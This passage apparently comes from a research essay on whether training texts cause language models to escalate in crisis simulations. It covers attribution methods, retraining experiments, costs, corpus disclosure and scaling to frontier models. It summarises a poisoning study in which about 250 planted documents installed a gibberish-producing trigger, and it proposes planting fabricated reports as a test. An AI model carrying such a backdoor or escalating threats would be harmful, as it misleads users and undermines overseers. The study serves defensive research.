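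Escalation raises the same problem. A pretrained model may already be able to imitate a hard-nosed strategic adviser, and a prompt about a crisis may elicit that character. Removing documents from the fine-tuning data would then not reduce escalation, even if the model had learned the character from pretraining texts.

### Effects spread over many documents

Suppose 10 million passages about war together raise a model's escalation measure, f, by 1, so each contributes one ten-millionth on average. Even if the top 1,000 passages were each a hundred times as influential as the average, removing them would lower f by only 0.01, which no realistic experiment could detect. The corpus hypothesis would still be true in its broad form.

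Documents can also substitute for one another. If two histories contain the same lesson and a model can learn it from either, removing just one changes nothing, but removing both changes the model. Each history would get a score near zero, and adding the scores would miss their joint effect. Strategic writing is full of such repetition, so a fair test has to remove groups of documents of several sizes, including groups that contain nearly every version of an argument.

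### Different methods give different lists

The choice of method would strongly affect which documents an investigator blamed. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven open models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

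The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods used the same kind of information, and it rarely passed 65 per cent when they used different kinds. Even among gradient-based methods, correcting for curvature produced an overall ranking that had almost no correlation with the uncorrected one.

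Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that the methods grouped together. Word matching often grouped documents by repeated instructions and templates, while the other methods picked up similarities in structure or behaviour. Some groups contained both safety examples, such as refusals, and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the two have no subject in common. A gradient method might similarly connect a naval ultimatum with a landlord's final notice, while word matching would not.

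The study did not test which lists were right, and disagreement alone does not show that any particular method is wrong. But if one method attributes escalation to Herman Kahn and another to video-game guides, only retraining can show which, if either, is right.

### Separating topic from stance

An attribution search for the sources of a model's nuclear threat will probably return many documents about nuclear crises, including arms-control treaties, survivors' memoirs and essays against deterrence. These documents might score highly only because they share a subject with the prompt, just as most of the top sentences for a fact about Warsaw might mention Poland but not Warsaw. The list alone would therefore not show that writing about nuclear war makes models threaten it.

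Researchers should label each passage by its topic, how the crisis in it turns out and whether the author approves. The labellers should not see the attribution scores. Suppose that 4 per cent of the corpus concerns war, but 60 per cent of the top-ranked passages do. War is then 15 times as common at the top, so the topic clearly matters to the ranking. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the crises in the corpus escalate. The ranking gives some sign that the outcome of a crisis matters if 90 per cent of the crises in the top passages escalate, but no sign if 70 per cent do.

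Attribution can target the difference in log-probability between an escalatory and a conciliatory action, but this solves only part of the problem, because a passage about missiles may still make "launch" more likely without affecting "negotiate".

### Whether escalation is suitable for this kind of test

Sindlinger and colleagues set two conditions for their method. Researchers must be able to separate the property from the rest of the corpus, and it must arise from particular documents rather than from combinations of many texts.

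Escalation only partly meets the first condition, because threats and settlements often appear in the same document and experts disagree about what counts as escalation. Labelling paragraphs instead of documents would help, although a single paragraph may not show whether a threat worked.

Escalation probably fails the second condition. Even facts only partly met it, since the Wikipedia model still gave most of them correctly after the researchers removed the sentences that stated them. A general readiness to answer threats with threats could come from novels, sports reports and internet forum arguments as well as military history.

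A narrower behaviour would be a better starting point. One example is making Schelling's argument that a state can gain leverage from a threat that "leaves something to chance", because neither side fully controls what happens next. The argument has distinctive wording and a limited literature. Researchers could remove that literature, retrain a small model and see whether it stops making the argument in crises. If it does, they can test whether attribution finds the removed texts. Success would show that the method can work in this field, but not where the general tendency to escalate comes from.

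### Combining attribution with retraining

A full test would start with a small model whose entire training corpus is available. The researchers would score passages using half of the crisis scenarios and keep the other half for testing, so that they do not repeat the easy check on GPT-2. They would then choose four groups with equal numbers of tokens:

- the passages with the highest influence scores
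- passages with average scores that match the first group in topic, genre and length
- random passages
- passages that a language-model judge considers most likely to encourage escalation

In some runs, the researchers would replace a group of passages with ordinary text, so that every model still trains on the same amount. In others, they would rewrite the passages so that the same crises end in settlements. Because rewriting also changes the style, control runs would use paraphrases that keep the original endings. Removing the lowest-scoring passages should make the model escalate more, which would be a useful check on the direction of the scores.

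The retraining has to include the stage where the passages first appeared. If they came from pretraining, repeating only the fine-tuning would not test their effect. Each group also needs several training runs. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about ten per group if runs vary as much as in the earlier example.

It would also be wise to plant documents with a known effect, such as a few thousand invented news reports in which one fictional state always answers sanctions with missile strikes. If the model learns this pattern but the attribution scores don't rank these reports highly, the scores' ranking of real documents deserves little trust.

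Suppose the model escalates in 20 per cent of crises after random passages are removed, 17 per cent after the topic-matched passages are removed, and 12 per cent after the top-scoring ones are removed. The topic would then account for 3 points, and whatever else distinguishes the top-scoring passages for another 5. The stance labels would help to show what that was.

| Result | Meaning for the corpus hypothesis |
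|---|---|
| Removing the top-scoring passages lowers escalation more than removing topic-matched ones, and most of them recommend escalation or show it succeeding | Strong support |
| Removing either of those groups lowers escalation equally, and random removal does not | Writing about war matters, but there is no evidence that its stance does |
| Small removals do nothing, but removing more and more escalatory passages steadily lowers escalation | Support for the broad version, but not for blaming a small canon |
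| The top-scoring passages mostly urge restraint, and removing them lowers escalation | Evidence against the claim that models need more such writing |
| Only rewriting lowers escalation | New texts can change the behaviour, but its source remains unknown |
| Removing every escalatory passage that labellers can find changes nothing, though the same test detects the planted documents | Strong evidence against |

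If removing the top-scoring passages had no effect, that alone would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the scores have often failed on easier problems. This is why the judge also selects passages to remove. If removing the judge's passages lowered escalation and removing the top-scoring ones did not, the texts would still be part of the cause, and the influence scores would have missed them.

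## Cost, undisclosed corpora and the distance to frontier models

The biggest obstacles to testing the corpus hypothesis are that developers keep the training texts of the strongest models secret, and that the models outsiders can afford to pretrain use thousands of times less computing than the strongest models. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since fine-tuning experiments would cost a few thousand dollars and even repeated pretraining from scratch would cost only a few million.

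### What training costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters. The models in the study of AI texts by Tice and colleagues had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each needed about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Tice and colleagues put one run at about 20,000 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia processor common in AI training. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so one run would cost about $59,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so a fair range is $55,000 to $71,000. The original study's $35,000 per run implies only $1.75 an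 hour. The team had access to a supercomputing centre in Bristol, which most groups lack.

Repeated runs make this design expensive. If runs vary as much as in the earlier example, detecting a 5-point difference takes about ten runs per corpus. Comparing ordinary web text with a corpus stripped of deterrence literature would then cost $1.2 million, and testing all four kinds of corpus would cost $2.4 million.

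Adding texts is much cheaper than removing them, because all the copies can share the early part of training. Repeating only the last 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 hours and cost $5,400, and a billion tokens of further training would cost about $110. But nobody can remove the deterrence literature from a model that has already trained on it, so the comparison that tests the corpus hypothesis is the most expensive one.

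Each run costs less on a smaller model, since cost rises with both parameters and tokens, but the whole experiment can cost more if the effect is also smaller. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues on first-person comments, starting early gave a 19-point lead in a model with 3 billion parameters and about 4 points in one with 1.7 billion. By the same arithmetic, a run would cost about $23,000 on the larger model and about $2,600 on the smaller. The number of runs needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so the smaller model would need (19/4)², or about 23, times as many runs. If results vary equally between runs on both models, the whole experiment would cost two and a half times as much on the smaller one.

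Adapters make fine-tuning much cheaper. Northen and Wang trained each model on their ecological texts in hours, using one to four H100-class processors, and their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Even ten hours on four processors would cost $118. At that price, the 50 training runs of the minimum experiment would cost about $5,900.

These sums leave out the cost of preparing the texts. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens. For a fine-tuning study, labor might be the largest expense. If experts took two minutes to label each of 10,000 passages and earned $60 an hour, the labels would cost $20,000, over three times as much as the training.

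### What attribution costs

When Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence, they also timed four methods on 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The last two columns below show their timings scaled to a billion documents, assuming an H100 would run at the same speed.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Years for a billion documents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 37 | $950,000 |
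| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 37 | $960,000 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 4.5 | $116,000 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 1.8 | $47,000 |

The work can be split across processors, so a thousand of them would finish 37 years of work in two weeks. But Kowal and colleagues left out of their timings the time needed to estimate the curvature of the loss and invert it, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. They estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples and only for the attention layers. They also cut examples off at 1,536 tokens, whereas one history book can run to 150,000.

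However, their code handled one example at a time, which is slow. At the measured speed, scoring the corpus of a model like those of Tice and colleagues would cost about $520,000, nine times as much as training the model. Good engineering could presumably remove most of that difference. An influence function needs the gradient of the loss on every document, and training calculates those gradients anyway, so an efficient search should cost roughly as much as one pass of training. Researchers can also trace many crisis choices in a single pass, as Grosse and colleagues did with other outputs, so a second scenario adds little to the cost.

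Projection difference is hard to apply to pretraining because it compares each training response with the model's own answer to the same prompt, and a web page has no prompt. Researchers might have the model continue each page from the middle and compare its continuation with the real second half, but no one has shown that this works.

Computing scores from only some of the model's layers saves money. When Kowal and colleagues kept every fifth or sixth layer, the scores correlated above 0.9 with those from all layers in most settings. For bad medical advice and maths mistakes, the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, so the shortcut needs checking for each new behaviour.

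Another option is to score only some of the documents. Suppose one document in a thousand is a transcript of a text-based game. A random sample of 10 million from a billion would contain about 10,000 of them, enough to estimate their average influence. But if one strategy book appears as 100 separate passages, the sample would contain one of them on average and would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A better plan is to score every document about war or diplomacy, so that books like this aren't missed, and a random 1 per cent of everything else, counting each of those 100 times when adding up influence.

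Researchers could also run the vector filter over every document and calculate influence only for the top 1 per cent. For a billion documents this would cost about $57,000 instead of $950,000. But the filter may discard the documents that matter, as it sometimes did in the fine-tuning tests. Kowal and colleagues found that the gradient-free scores agreed better with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions, so the filter is a poor first stage for calculating ordinary influence.

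Calculating influence for 100,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter rejected would test the filter for about $95. If hardly any of them score higher than the documents it kept, the saving from filtering was probably worth it. If many do, the filter has selected texts that sound escalatory and missed the ones that shaped the model's choice.

### Who has the corpus

Someone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can calculate how its choices would respond to any change in them, but can't score the training texts' influence on those choices without having the texts. Outsiders have both the weights and the texts for only a minority of models, none of which is among the strongest.

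In October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman) audited what developers disclose about pretraining, scoring 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 criteria from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. GPT-5.6 made a first pass through the documents, and both researchers checked every score. The 27 open-weight releases, whose developers publish the model but little of what went into it, met 5.19 criteria on average. The 14 open-source releases, which come with training code and substantial access to the data, met 16.07. Some of that gap exists because the groups were defined partly by access to data.

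Newer releases were not reliably better documented. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of each, but later Llama reports have no equivalent breakdown. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last three releases. A lower score does not always mean that a developer withdrew information, because the audit credited old information only where the new documents said that it still applied.

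Some of the missing information matters for studying escalation. None of the open-weight releases adequately disclosed how its corpus divides by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns war. Only two of all 41 releases adequately broke down their corpus by language, information that would help test Touchent's idea about Japanese writing on the atomic bomb. No release adequately documented the overlap between its training data and the tests used to evaluate the model. A model might have trained on published papers about crisis simulations, including their prompts, and recognise the simulation when tested.

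The audit did not cover closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which most of the crisis studies tested. Outsiders do not have access to these models' weights or training texts.

The open-source group includes the OLMo, K2 and Marin families. OLMo 3 and Marin both have 32-billion-parameter versions, which are large enough to play a crisis game with some competence. Tice and colleagues have also released their 6.9-billion-parameter models, the filtered corpus and the synthetic documents, and suggest using them to study attribution. Since the models differ mainly in which known texts about AI they were trained on, they would be good for testing attribution methods before anyone uses those methods to study escalation. All 14 open-source releases gave access to data and code, but only three adequately documented the mix of subjects. Outsiders can still measure that mix themselves, which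 they can't do when a corpus is undisclosed.

What each kind of researcher can do depends mostly on this access.

| Test | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis games | Use of the finished model | Almost anyone |
| Further training on chosen texts | Open weights or a developer's fine-tuning service | Small research groups |
| Pretraining with texts removed | A corpus and at least $55,000 per run | Well-funded groups, on small models |
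| Tracing choices to pretraining texts | The weights and the corpus | Anyone for open-data models, only the developer for the rest |
| Pretraining a frontier model without certain texts | A developer's corpus and full training budget | Only the developer |

Developers could help test the claim without publishing their corpora. Anthropic ran influence functions on its own models in 2023. A developer could do the same for a set of crisis choices and report how much of the influence came from strategic writing, news, fiction and game transcripts. It could also let outsiders check whether particular texts are in the corpus. Neither step would be conclusive, because outsiders would have to trust the developer's categories, but both would be better than guessing.

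### Four thousand times less computing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have passed it, because the computing used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020. Estimates for closed models are rough, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, "Speculative". In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. A commenter replies that the company's largest models may well have used more.

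If training a frontier model takes roughly 10²⁶ floating-point operations, it needs about 4,400 times as much computing as each model trained by Tice and colleagues. At the same efficiency and rental price, one run would cost about $260 million. Nobody will pay for ten such runs per corpus to study escalation, so researchers need to know whether results from small models carry over to frontier models.

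The best evidence that a small number of texts might influence a large model comes from research on sabotaging training data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and slipped in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus.

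This makes the argument about a small canon a little more credible, because a tiny share of the training data does not by itself rule out an effect. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 training tokens. The hundred strategy books of the earlier calculation make up a comparable share, one in 1.6 million, and contain over 30 times as many tokens as the planted documents.

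But the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so the model learned no other response to it. A naval blockade appears in thousands of histories and news reports, and the model learns from those as well as from whatever Schelling wrote. For such a common situation, the share of escalatory texts should matter again. The sabotage result would apply best to something rarer, such as a prompt that asks for advice in the specialised language of deterrence theory, which few texts outside the canon use.

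Effects that appear in several families of models are more likely to appear in a new one. Northen and Wang trained five models of three designs on their ecological texts, and harmful choices under pressure fell in all five on at least one test. The reductions varied in size, and each result came from one training run. The most recent of the five, Qwen3.8-27B, made only 11 harmful choices in 300 before the training, which left little to reduce. If frontier models come to make harmful choices that rarely in crisis games, an experiment will need harsher scenarios to find any effect.

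The first reason to doubt that these findings apply to frontier models is post-training. Tice and colleagues used none of the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that is now common at the leading companies. Their safety examples also dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, while their tests were about deception and power-seeking. The effect of the pretraining texts may have lasted partly because post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being tested, which a frontier developer could target directly. The gap between small experiments and frontier models may also widen if companies expand post-training, the stage that small experiments imitate least well. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but expected the total to grow again once OpenAI learned to scale up post-training productively.

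This may matter less for escalation, because developers have more reason to train models not to deceive users than to train them on how a president should respond to a blockade.

A more serious objection is that frontier models reason better. A small model that picks a threat may only be continuing the text in the most familiar way. A frontier model can work out that the rules reward the more aggressive side, and might reach the same threat without any influence from its corpus. It might equally use reasoning to overcome a bad habit learned from the corpus. Tice and colleagues say their models could not manage the long tasks and tool use that a more realistic test would need. The closest evidence at larger scale is OpenAI's experiment, in which the same documents had no significant average effect on tasks with tools.

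Ji and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining when they are trained further. Tice and colleagues take that evidence to suggest that the tendency grows with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. If so, a few million tokens of diplomatic history may shift an 8-billion-parameter model but have little effect on a frontier one. The same finding strengthens another part of the corpus hypothesis, because a tendency learned in pretraining should survive post-training better in a large model than in a small one. A fine-tuning experiment on a small model could therefore overstate how much new texts would change a frontier model, and understate how much its pretraining texts still influence it.

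Later training can still undo the benefits of earlier training. Tice and colleagues report that the effect of their documents survived further training on harmless material, but that the documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

The direction of an effect seems more likely than its size to carry over to frontier models. If removing deterrence texts made a 7-billion-parameter model escalate less in all ten runs, that would be good evidence that such texts can teach escalation, but not that they account for much of what GPT or Claude does. If removing them changed nothing, the model might just have been too small. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would help, but going from 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens to 7 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens increases training compute only 40-fold, and extending the trend another 4,400-fold to frontier models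 would be a guess.

### Beating cheaper methods at the same cost

Attribution is expensive and has often failed simple tests. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper from November 2026, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues propose what it must achieve to be worth using. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, so researchers should use it to find a property of the documents that they can test on other corpora. For escalation, that property might be that a leader makes a threat and the other side gives in.

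A filter based on that property would then have to outperform filters from cheaper methods on new text at the same total cost, including the cost of discovering the property. If the attribution search cost $57,000 and a rival team just asked a language model which texts encourage escalation, the rivals could spend the difference on roughly one more pretraining run. Matlin and colleagues say that their position fails if attribution cannot produce the better filter at equal cost. They report no experiments of their own.

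Their main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by a tenth at most. Dropping half reduced it by a third but made the model worse at predicting text in general. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Once the researchers corrected for this and penalised only about 2 per cent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters, which is modest support for applying small-model results to larger models. But all the models trained on the same corpus, and nobody has compared the method with a toxicity classifier that needs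 little compute, given the same budget.

An escalation study could have the same problem with whole documents, so scoring passages or even single sentences may be worth the extra effort.

On the evidence so far, attribution would often do worse in this comparison, as EK-FAC did worse than a language-model judge when Rosser and Lee looked for bad financial advice. But reckless advice is easy for a judge to recognise. Attribution has a better chance where people do not know what to look for. It could also help where texts in one category have opposite effects. If accounts of successful threats make a model escalate and accounts of negotiated settlements restrain it, removing all military history might change nothing, and only a finer search would reveal the two effects.

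Matlin and colleagues warn that attribution has little to explain when a model performs near chance, as Tice and colleagues' model trained on ordinary web text did. Researchers should therefore check that a small model makes nuclear threats consistently before tracing them to Herman Kahn's writing or any other source.

The equal-cost standard is better suited to a developer deciding what to train on next than to testing the corpus hypothesis, which is about the effects of past training. A slow, expensive method that correctly identified where escalation came from would be valuable even if a cheap filter reduced escalation just as much. Matlin and colleagues separate the question of which data contributed to a behaviour from the question of whether changing the data helps, and note that a change can succeed without confirming the explanation behind it.
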